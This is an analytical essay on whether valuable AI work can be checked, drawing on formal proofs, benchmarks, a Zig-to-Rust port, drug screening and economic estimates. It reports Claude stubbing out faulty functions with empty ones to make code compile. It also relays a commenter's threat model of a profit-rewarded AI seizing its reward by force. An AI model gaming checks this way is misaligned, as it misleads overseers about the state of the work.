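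In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of their target failures. This is good evidence against the view that safety research as a whole is too hard to automate. But these failures were already known, so the work didn't test whether AI can find a failure that nobody has thought of, or combine all the evidence into a sound judgment that a new system is safe.

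Failures that nobody has thought of also make checking harder. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagined asking an AI whether a paper was missing any important idea. If the AI names one, a researcher can usually check whether it is right, but she can't check an answer that nothing is missing.

### Whether markets find out bad judgment

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that businesses face similar problems. A company that wants AI to design products or plan strategy also has to tell good work from bad, so he expects strong economic incentives to improve evaluation.

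Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Carlsmith's essay that most of the economy doesn't need better evaluation. If you hire a lousy head of marketing, he argued, you eventually notice the lack of new customers. He made exceptions for problems like bridge design and alignment research, because their failures are far off and catastrophic.

Carlsmith replied mainly by asking whether Byrnes meant that people can evaluate almost everything by waiting for it to fail, with alignment and bridge-building as exceptions. Carlsmith's essay had already given a more substantive answer, which was that whether a strategy made money is a usable test in the long run, but training AI on that signal takes a long time and yields few examples.

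Byrnes had read this answer and rejected it. He pointed out that people went to the moon without first training on moon landings. He imagined giving an AI $100,000 and promising it a reward if its owner could later withdraw $1 billion. The owner would wait a year before giving the reward, while lawyers and accountants looked for foul play. She would not need to understand any of the AI's decisions.

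If she gave the money to only one AI and it succeeded, she would have good evidence of its skill, since few people multiply their money 10,000 times by luck. If she gave the same sum to 10,000 AIs and one succeeded, she would know much less, because about one would be expected to win by luck if they all made fair bets at odds of 10,000 to one. Byrnes also didn't think the arrangement was safe. He expected it to produce enormous profits until an AI could take the reward by force.

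Both men therefore regard safety as a special case, but they disagree about ordinary business. If Byrnes is right, safety research is a poor guide to corporate strategy, since a company can usually survive a bad decision and replace whoever made it.

However, his example involves a disastrous manager, while the value of delegating may depend on much smaller differences. Markets can expose terrible judgment quickly but still be slow to show which of two competent decision-makers is better. Suppose a company's sales growth typically varies by about 5 percentage points from year to year for reasons unrelated to marketing. A head of marketing who reduced growth by 20 points would stand out within a year. An AI that raised it by 2 points would be valuable, but the company would need about 39 years of results to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, if it accepted a 5 percent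 risk of detecting one when there was none.

In another comment on Carlsmith's essay, a reader argued that companies can ultimately judge AI capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue, while people can evaluate alignment research only with their own judgment, which may be faulty. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate. If so, companies that first delegate the work they can check most easily will speed up the building of powerful AI before they speed up the work of judging whether it is safe.

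## The case that mathematics and software are valuable and checkable

Mathematics and software are the most obvious counterexamples to the idea that more valuable work is harder to check. A computer may need only minutes to check a proof that settles a decades-old question. Developers can retest a program after every change, even if it runs on millions of devices. If much of the value of AI lies in work like this, delegating the most checkable work first will capture that value early.

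### How Lean checks a proof

A referee checks an ordinary proof by reading it for gaps. A long proof can take her months, and she may still miss an error. A proof assistant such as Lean automates most of this work. A mathematician first writes her definitions and theorem in Lean's formal language. She or an AI then writes the proof, and Lean expands it into a chain of very small steps. A short program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps under a fixed set of rules.

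An even number is twice some whole number. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers, 2j and 2k, is also even, someone has to supply a whole number that gives the sum when doubled. That number is j + k, and Lean's kernel checks that 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). The check doesn't depend on how the person found j + k or whether they are honest, so Lean is well suited to checking the work of AI systems that nobody fully trusts.

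But people still have to check the formal statement itself. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, since there are no such primes. A mistake in a long list of conditions can similarly make an important-looking theorem apply to nothing. Lean's conventions can also mislead people. In its arithmetic of natural numbers, which has no negative numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0. And a proof may depend on an extra axiom that assumes the hardest step. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, but only does so on request.

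Even so, Lean leaves people with much less to read. Suppose a proof runs to 300 pages, while the theorem and its definitions take up 10. A referee who can check five pages a day needs 60 days for the whole proof, but only two for the theorem and definitions.

AI systems now produce formal proofs of results mathematicians had long wanted. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) collects ten results by an internal model, each with a Lean proof, and OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI says that nobody had made progress on the main result in any of the ten problems for at least a decade.

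### Problems with an answer key

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a simpler check. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, so a program can compare the model's answer with the key. Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated. Wei's law predicts this kind of progress on work that is easy to verify.

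The two scores come from different sets of problems, because many of the originals contained mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. If Tier 4 had the same error rate, and every error made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect solver would have scored about 58 percent on the original set. The corrections therefore can't explain most of the rise from 5 percent. But they show that a check can be instant and inexpensive but often wrong, even when specialists design the questions to be easy to mark.

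### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Solutions to open problems can't be checked against known answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

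Some of the results would be very valuable to mathematicians if they are right. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of exactly one half. The manuscript claims a weaker result, that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal.

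Only about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not. The share can be much lower within a field. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told New Scientist that he looked at 30 manuscripts related to his speciality in number theory, and that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof (quoted in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)).

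OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some of them to repair proofs or correct claims. It is unclear who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

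The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2 percent of the total, but that share is a poor guide to how many errors remain, because most readers had barely started. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

Outside confirmation has been slow. When OpenAI released the manuscripts, mathematicians had not confirmed the claims about famous problems, and the independent advisory group it consulted had not endorsed them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If an expert needed two weeks to check each of the 216 families without a formal proof, checking them all would take more than eight years of expert time. The model needed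 the equivalent of about 27 days of ChatGPT Pro to produce them.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. Readers could have started with results that were very likely to be true, and OpenAI could have spent the extra time formalising the rest.

### What a formal proof leaves to mathematicians

Even a result with a Lean proof can cause confusion. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. The check was very fast for a problem that had been open for nearly 90 years.

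A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. If Hansen is right, mathematicians can trust the result, but the Lean proof does not verify the paper's argument, which they would read to learn why the result is true.

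Outsiders sometimes can't check a proof because it hasn't been released. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of modern physics, is mathematically sound. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

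Lean also can't be used to judge whether a theorem matters. Many physicists think the Yang–Mills question has little relevance because the theory already predicts what they observe, but mathematicians have wanted an answer for decades. The same announcement included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the disproof is right, computer scientists will have to reconsider how quickly many practical tasks can be done. Lean proofs would give equal assurance that both results are correct, regardless of their value.

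Much of the value of a proof also comes from understanding it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejects the claim that the release advances mathematics at all. The association isn't neutral, but a proof assistant couldn't settle its disagreement with Kontorovich.

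OpenAI's model may also have chosen some of the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. If so, OpenAI delegated the choice of questions as well as the proofs, and Lean can check only the proofs.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Software developers can also check their work automatically, by running tests. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun gets more than 22 million downloads a month, and it had repeated crashes and memory leaks because programmers had forgotten to release memory or had released it twice. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail,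 though Sumner has a stake in how it is seen, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner tried the process on three files and then extended it to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another corrected it. At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves.

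The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could test the new program as easily as the old one. On one version of Linux, it ran more than 60,000 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code 11 days after starting, once it passed every test on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

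By July, Sumner knew of 19 new bugs, all of which his team had fixed. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. Anthropic has used the new version in Claude Code, its programming tool, since June. Willison (2026), an independent developer, found traces of the Rust version in his own copy.

The tests had missed these faults. In one, a line of code added a file to a list and checked the result. Zig ran the whole line in every version of the program. The Rust line looked almost identical, but Rust removes such checks from the version it builds for users. That version never added the file to the list, so the feature broke for some users even though it worked for developers. In another, Claude left in a temporary value that cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

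Claude also found ways to satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked it to get the code to compile, it replaced faulty functions with empty ones. He noticed and changed the instructions. An owner who looked only at the falling number of compiler errors would have thought the project was going well.

A translation is also unusually easy to check, because the new program should do what the old one does. Bun's developers had spent years writing the tests for other reasons, so Sumner didn't have to write them. A team building a new product has no old version to compare it with, so somebody has to decide what the tests should require.

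### When tests reject good code

Tests can also reject working code. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, used automated tests to check models' fixes for 500 real problems from open-source software. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

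That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a programmer who fixed every problem correctly could score as low as 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them pass a flawed test by reproducing the solution it was written to accept. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect memorization rather than programming skill.

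Developers had used the benchmark for well over a year before OpenAI abandoned it. Most companies have less reason to audit their own tests, since nobody outside the company is competing to pass them.

### When people can't keep up with the code

Tests miss some faults, so software companies also ask people to review changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

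By April 2026 the average active developer was making 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. He and colleagues' main estimate of the gain from AI is 46 percent, after allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company. The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, with generous budgets and many new projects.

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. For every 100 pull requests before the change, this works out roughly as follows:

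| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Automated reviewers filled much of that gap, covering about 84 percent of pull requests by the end, up from 19 percent.

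The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers had to reverse stayed flat, and He and colleagues found no increase in bug fixes shortly after AI-written changes. But these measures miss faults that take longer to appear and code that works but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues also found that the extra pull requests were larger and more often added features or fixed bugs, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, though these findings don't measure how much the extra code was worth.

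### Choosing what to prove or build

The best evidence on whether more code leads to more value comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). With increases of 180 and 30 percent, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

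This suggests much of the extra work has not yet reached users. But downloads are a poor measure of value. People have limited time to try new software, and improving a program they already use may not attract new users. Claude Code started 10 percent faster on Linux with the new Bun, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed.

The gain from the Bun port is hard to quantify. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand. At $300,000 each, that would cost $900,000, compared with about $165,000 for Claude at standard prices. But Bun would never have paid for a manual port, and would realistically have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The value of delegating is therefore whatever users gain from a more stable program, less the cost of producing it, rather than the $735,000 difference. The tests can't measure that value.

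They also can't show that Rust was the right choice. Sumner considered keeping Zig and adopting stricter rules for managing memory, and he doesn't blame Zig for Bun's bugs. But fast translation made the choice much less risky, because he could find out in a week whether the port would work instead of having to commit a team to it for a year.

The value of a project depends on choosing well and on doing the work well, and it has no fixed split between the two. Suppose a company can choose one of ten projects. One is worth $10 million and the others are worth $100,000 each. People would succeed at any given project 30 percent of the time, and AI would succeed 90 percent of the time. Before costs, the expected results are:

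| | People do the work | AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses at random | $0.33 million | $0.98 million |
| The company chooses the best project | $3 million | $9 million |

Giving the checkable work to AI adds about $6 million if the company already chooses well, but only about $650,000 if it chooses at random. Critics are right that choosing well can be worth more than doing the work well. But the company shouldn't necessarily delegate the choice, since people may already choose well enough to get most of the gain.

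The company could also attempt all ten projects instead of choosing one. If AI can attempt each for $165,000, all ten would cost $1.65 million and bring in an expected $9.81 million, leaving about $8.2 million. Picking the best project in advance would leave about $8.8 million, so good judgment would now add only about $700,000. Cheap, checkable work can therefore replace a good deal of the hard-to-verify judgment about which project to choose.

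OpenAI did something similar when it gave its model 4,000 problems. The approach works best when people can quickly tell which results are worth having. Software companies can watch what their customers use, though usage is an imperfect guide to value. Mathematicians have to read the results first, and some theorems turn out to be useful only decades later. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the model succeeds, or whether it does worse on the problems mathematicians care about most.

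## The case that experimental science is valuable and checkable

Experiments also let people check valuable work without following the reasoning behind it. An experiment tests a claim against the physical world, whereas a proof assistant can establish only what follows from a set of axioms. This makes biology and medicine promising fields for delegation, since an AI's idea for a drug can be very valuable and a laboratory can test whether the drug does what the AI predicted. But quick laboratory tests don't show whether a drug helps patients live longer or feel better, and the tests that give better evidence of this take years.

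### Checking a result without following the reasoning

Suppose an AI proposes a protein that should stick to a particular toxin. A laboratory can make the protein, mix it with the toxin and measure whether the two bind, without knowing why the AI chose that protein. The researchers need to write down the prediction before they see the result, and to test a protein that shouldn't bind, in case the equipment is faulty. If a second laboratory gets the same result, it hardly matters whether the AI was honest.

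A result can hold up even when the reasoning behind it was wrong. In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a toxin in the body caused mania. While looking for it, he injected guinea pigs with lithium salts, saw that they became calm, and tried lithium on his patients. His theory was mistaken, but later trials confirmed that lithium treats mania.

A successful experiment is also weak evidence for the explanation that came with it. If a protein designed by an AI binds to the toxin, a company can use that protein, but the company should be more careful about designing ten more based on the same theory.

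### The arithmetic of a screen

Drug companies often begin by testing many molecules to see which act on a target. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 candidates are active and each test costs $500. Finding 20 active ones by testing at random takes about 2,000 tests and costs $1 million. If an AI draws up a shortlist on which 20 percent are active, finding 20 takes about 100 tests and costs $50,000.

The company can also run a cheap track-record check on the shortlist. Testing a first batch of 20 molecules from the list would cost $10,000 and take a few weeks. If the AI's hit rate is 20 percent, there is a 93 percent chance that at least two will be active. If the list is no better than a random selection, that probability is under 2 percent.

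A better shortlist makes a positive test result more likely to be correct. Suppose the test wrongly reports 1 percent of inactive molecules as active. The random screen would produce about 20 false hits alongside its 20 real ones, while the shortlist would produce about one false hit. But testing the shortlist provides little information about the 9,900 molecules the AI left out. About 80 of them would be active, and the best drug might be one of those.

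A hit rate of 20 percent is realistic for some tasks. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with little human help after the initial instructions. More than 20 percent of the designs worked. Laboratory tests confirmed at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Enterprise DNA (2026), a secondary source, gives the totals as 354 hits from 1,320 designs and puts the usual rate at 10 to 15 percent. At the usual rate, the same number of hits would have taken roughly 2,400 to 3,500 designs.

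The hit rate varied widely between targets, from zero for at least one to as high as 90 percent for some. Anthropic also mostly chose targets that other researchers had studied extensively. A company interested in one unfamiliar protein would learn more from 20 tests on that protein than from the average hit rate.

### From a hit to a medicine

A molecule that acts on its target in a dish may still be useless as a medicine. Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the AI-designed candidates furthest along in development. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. It says going from the target to a candidate ready for formal safety studies took about 18 months, including tests on cells and animals.

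Trials in people took longer. In 2025, about four years after Insilico picked the molecule, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial was designed mainly to test safety. It would take a larger and longer trial to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

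The table shows typical figures for a new drug. The screening figures come from the example above. The figures for refinement and animal tests come from estimates that Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010. The times and success rates for trials come from the industry group BIO's study of 2011 to 2020, and the trial costs, in 2013 dollars, come from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016).

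| Stage | What it checks | Cost | Time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer prediction | Whether a model expects the molecule to work | Mostly computing | Hours to days | – |
| Laboratory test | Whether it acts on the target | $500 | Days to weeks | 20% of the shortlist |
| Refinement and animal tests | Whether it is safe enough to try in people | $18 million | 4.5 years | 44% |
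| Phase 1 trial | Safety and dose in people | $25 million | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 trial | Early signs of benefit | $59 million | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 trial | Benefit and harm in many patients | $255 million | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | Whether the evidence justifies approval | Small beside the trials | 1.3 years | 91% |

Only about 8 percent of drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. The cost estimates are uncertain because drug companies supplied the data confidentially and other researchers have arrived at lower figures. Even at a tenth of the estimated cost, a phase 3 trial would cost about 50,000 times as much as the laboratory test.

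Checks become slower and more expensive for reasons that better computing can't easily remove. People vary more than cells in a dish, so a trial needs many of them. Some diseases take years to get worse. Detecting rare harms also takes many patients. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, researchers would have to treat about 3,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such injury.

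Stopping at an earlier check can be disastrous. In the 1980s doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. Doctors could confirm this suppression with a heart monitor within days. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The monitor readings were correct, but suppressing irregular heartbeats was a bad proxy for survival.

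### Where the savings are

Based on the figures in the table, drug companies spend about $1.2 billion on trials for every drug that wins approval, because most of the money goes to drugs that fail. The AI shortlist saves $950,000 on screening, which is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the trial spending.

If an AI were instead better at choosing targets, so that 40 percent of drugs passed phase 2 rather than 29 percent, trial spending per approved drug would fall by about $200 million, to about $1 billion. Critics of delegating the most checkable work first can reasonably point to this case, because in drug research the more valuable choice is also the slower one to check.

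It is still possible to check whether an AI chooses drugs better than people do. A phase 2 trial gives a fairly clear answer about one drug, but comparing the AI's choices with people's takes many trials. It would take about 110 phase 2 trials, costing about $6.5 billion, to have an 80 percent chance of recognising an AI that is better and only a 5 percent risk of crediting one that is not. No single company could easily run that many for this purpose, but the industry already runs far more, so companies could learn the answer by pooling their results.

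### What counts as new

Biologists can sometimes spend months arguing about the originality of a result that took days to confirm. In 2026 researchers reported on genomes that a generative model had proposed for ΦX174, a very small virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. They tested nearly 300 in the laboratory and found 16 viable, according to *Собрать и объяснить* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Viability is easy to check because the virus either reproduces in bacteria or doesn't.

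It is less clear whether the viruses were new. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a blogger with academic experience of such viruses, argues that they were not really new. eukaryote compares the model to one trained on 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner* that, when prompted with the opening line, produces something very like the rest. Growing the viruses can't settle this objection, because people first have to agree on how different a genome must be to count as new.

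### The enzyme system and the credit for it

A bigger dispute followed in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 for a closer look. Beside one of these genes, an agent noticed repeated DNA sequences arranged like those in CRISPR.

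Searching DNA sequences for unexpected features is a good task to delegate to AI. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features specified in advance, so they overlook any others. An expert reading the DNA might notice such a feature, but no expert can read billions of sequences. Once an agent has pointed out the repeats, anyone with the sequence can see them.

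Anthropic's scientists then checked whether the repeats do anything. They reexamined data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria and put the repeats into *E. coli*. Both times they found small RNA molecules made from the repeats, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those molecules. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Dario Amodei said the system might be a new gene-editing mechanism, but that Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were preliminary and didn't demonstrate gene editing.

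Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen told CNN that his group had already made "essentially the same finding". He says the group had worked on the system for four years without publishing and had shared its research with Claude during that time (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

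Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's unpublished work.

Parts of the system were already public. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described a similar enzyme in the virus MarsHill, along with the stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic claims that Claude recognised the repeats and connected them with the enzyme and a neighbouring gene. Amodei also said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

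Credit for the finding is therefore harder to verify here than the finding itself. Another laboratory could repeat the RNA tests in weeks, but no laboratory test could show whether Mestre's conversations had influenced Claude. Dated notes from Copenhagen could show that his group was first, but not that any information had passed to the model. Yoon and colleagues use transcripts of the search to show that an agent noticed the repeats by reading the DNA, but the transcripts can't show what the model had learned beforehand. Somebody independent would have to inspect the training data to find that out.

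The answer also affects how much the delegation was worth, though it doesn't change the DNA. Claude brought the finding forward by perhaps a few months if the Copenhagen group was about to publish, but its contribution was much larger if nobody else would have noticed the repeats for a decade.

### Testing a hypothesis and choosing a research programme

A hypothesis is a claim that an experiment can test, for example that a protein binds to a toxin. A research programme is a long series of experiments based on shared assumptions about where the answers are. Scientists can spend years on the wrong programme even if they check every experiment in it.

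This happened in the genetics of depression. From the 1990s, researchers looked for links between depression and a few genes that seemed likely to matter, including one that affects the brain chemical serotonin. They published hundreds of studies, many of which reported a link. In 2019 Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most studied genes, using data on about 62,000 to 443,000 people, depending on the analysis. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes.

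Other researchers could have checked any of those studies by repeating it with more people. But the programme was based on the assumption that single genes had large effects, which made small studies look adequate. Suppose 50 percent of healthy people carry a gene variant. If 60 percent of people with depression carry it, a study needs about 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only 51 percent carry it, the study needs about 31,000 people in each group for the same chance.

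Small studies also produced false leads. If 200 teams test a variant that has no effect, and each accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, about ten will report a link. Journals prefer positive results, so readers may see those ten and few of the other 190. An AI that ran such studies perfectly would have produced more false leads at a lower cost if people had kept the same assumptions.

A funder who delegates experiments to AI could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what result would end the programme. In the depression case, a funder might have paid for one very large study of the most promising gene before supporting another hundred small ones. Teams could have pooled their patients to run it long before 2019.

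The programme eventually received a clear verdict, so the choice of research direction in an experimental field can be easier to judge than industrial policy. But the verdict took more than 20 years, and nobody knows what psychiatrists would have discovered if they had spent the same money on something else.

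## The case that most value comes from many routine tasks

If AI is valuable mainly because it can do ordinary work throughout the economy, handling millions of orders, schedules and payments may be worth more than a few brilliant strategies or discoveries. This is a direct reply to the claim that most of AI's value lies in a few decisions nobody can check. Proofs, software and new drugs are weaker counterexamples because critics can treat them as exceptions.

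### Why AI company leaders expect more from science

The heads of several AI companies expect AI to matter most in science. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, hopes that AI will cure all diseases and "solve energy". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compares AI to the transistor, which spread throughout the economy, but he expects AI's greatest effect to be on science.

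There is good reason to expect this, because someone has to make a discovery only once before everyone can use it, while paying an invoice correctly helps two companies once.

### What research has contributed to growth

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They start with labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9 percent a year in the United States between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to research and development (R&D) paid for by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add about the same again for public research, which gives

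R&D's share of growth = (0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 1.9 ≈ 21 percent

About half of the growth came from capital deepening, meaning workers had more and better equipment. Much of the rest came from things like better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing know-how.

Erdil and Barnett also compare elasticities, which measure the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of labour is about 0.6, and they put the elasticity of R&D at about a fifth of that, or 0.12. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D. They conclude that AI will create the most value by automating whatever the economy already pays most for, which is ordinary work.

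The same figures suggest that research is unusually valuable for its size. If the R&D elasticity applies to researchers' labour, 1 percent more of that labour adds a fifth as much output as 1 percent more labour in general, at a twentieth of the cost, so each dollar spent on it adds about four times as much. Research would make up about 5 percent of spending on labour and about 17 percent of the combined effect on output (0.12 out of 0.72). Value is somewhat concentrated in research, but much less than the critics' argument requires.

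### What a broad spread of value would mean

In the earlier example, an organisation that delegated the more checkable half of its 100 decisions could capture as little as 11 percent of the value, because ten decisions carried most of it. If those ten carried only 30 percent, it would capture at least 39 percent. If all 100 were equally valuable, it would capture 50 percent whichever ones were hard to check. When value is spread more evenly, the first step of the critics' argument fails, and it no longer matters much whether the more valuable decisions are harder to check.

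Erdil and Barnett's evidence is fairly good against the view that most of the value lies in research, but weaker against the view that it lies in strategy. Their figures don't show that value is evenly spread outside research. Spending on labour includes the pay of executives and senior officials, and a few of their decisions may be worth far more than the rest. Erdil and Barnett also credit better management, among other things, with raising productivity, and it can be very hard to tell whether a company has chosen the right way to manage itself.

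### Spillovers, health and research that speeds up research

One objection to the Epoch argument is that growth statistics understate the value of research because of spillovers, or benefits to people who didn't pay for it. A company that invents a better battery also helps the rivals who copy it. Erdil and Barnett agree that most of the benefit of R&D goes to others, and see this as a reason for companies to use AI for other work.

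They also point out that the US spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and about $1 trillion on private R&D, roughly in line with what each contributes to growth. This doesn't answer the objection, since firms have little reason to pay for benefits that go to their rivals. Their better reply is to assume that R&D causes all the growth in total factor productivity, the growth that more labour and capital can't explain. Even then, estimates by Bloom and colleagues (2020) imply that the elasticity of output with respect to R&D is about 0.3, half that of labour, so research would account for about a third of their combined effect.

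Another objection is that output is the wrong measure. In 2006 the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated that permanently reducing US cancer deaths by 1 percent would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future Americans. Most of that is the value people place on living longer, which GDP doesn't count. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) similarly notes that discussions of AI are far more about jobs and output than about health.

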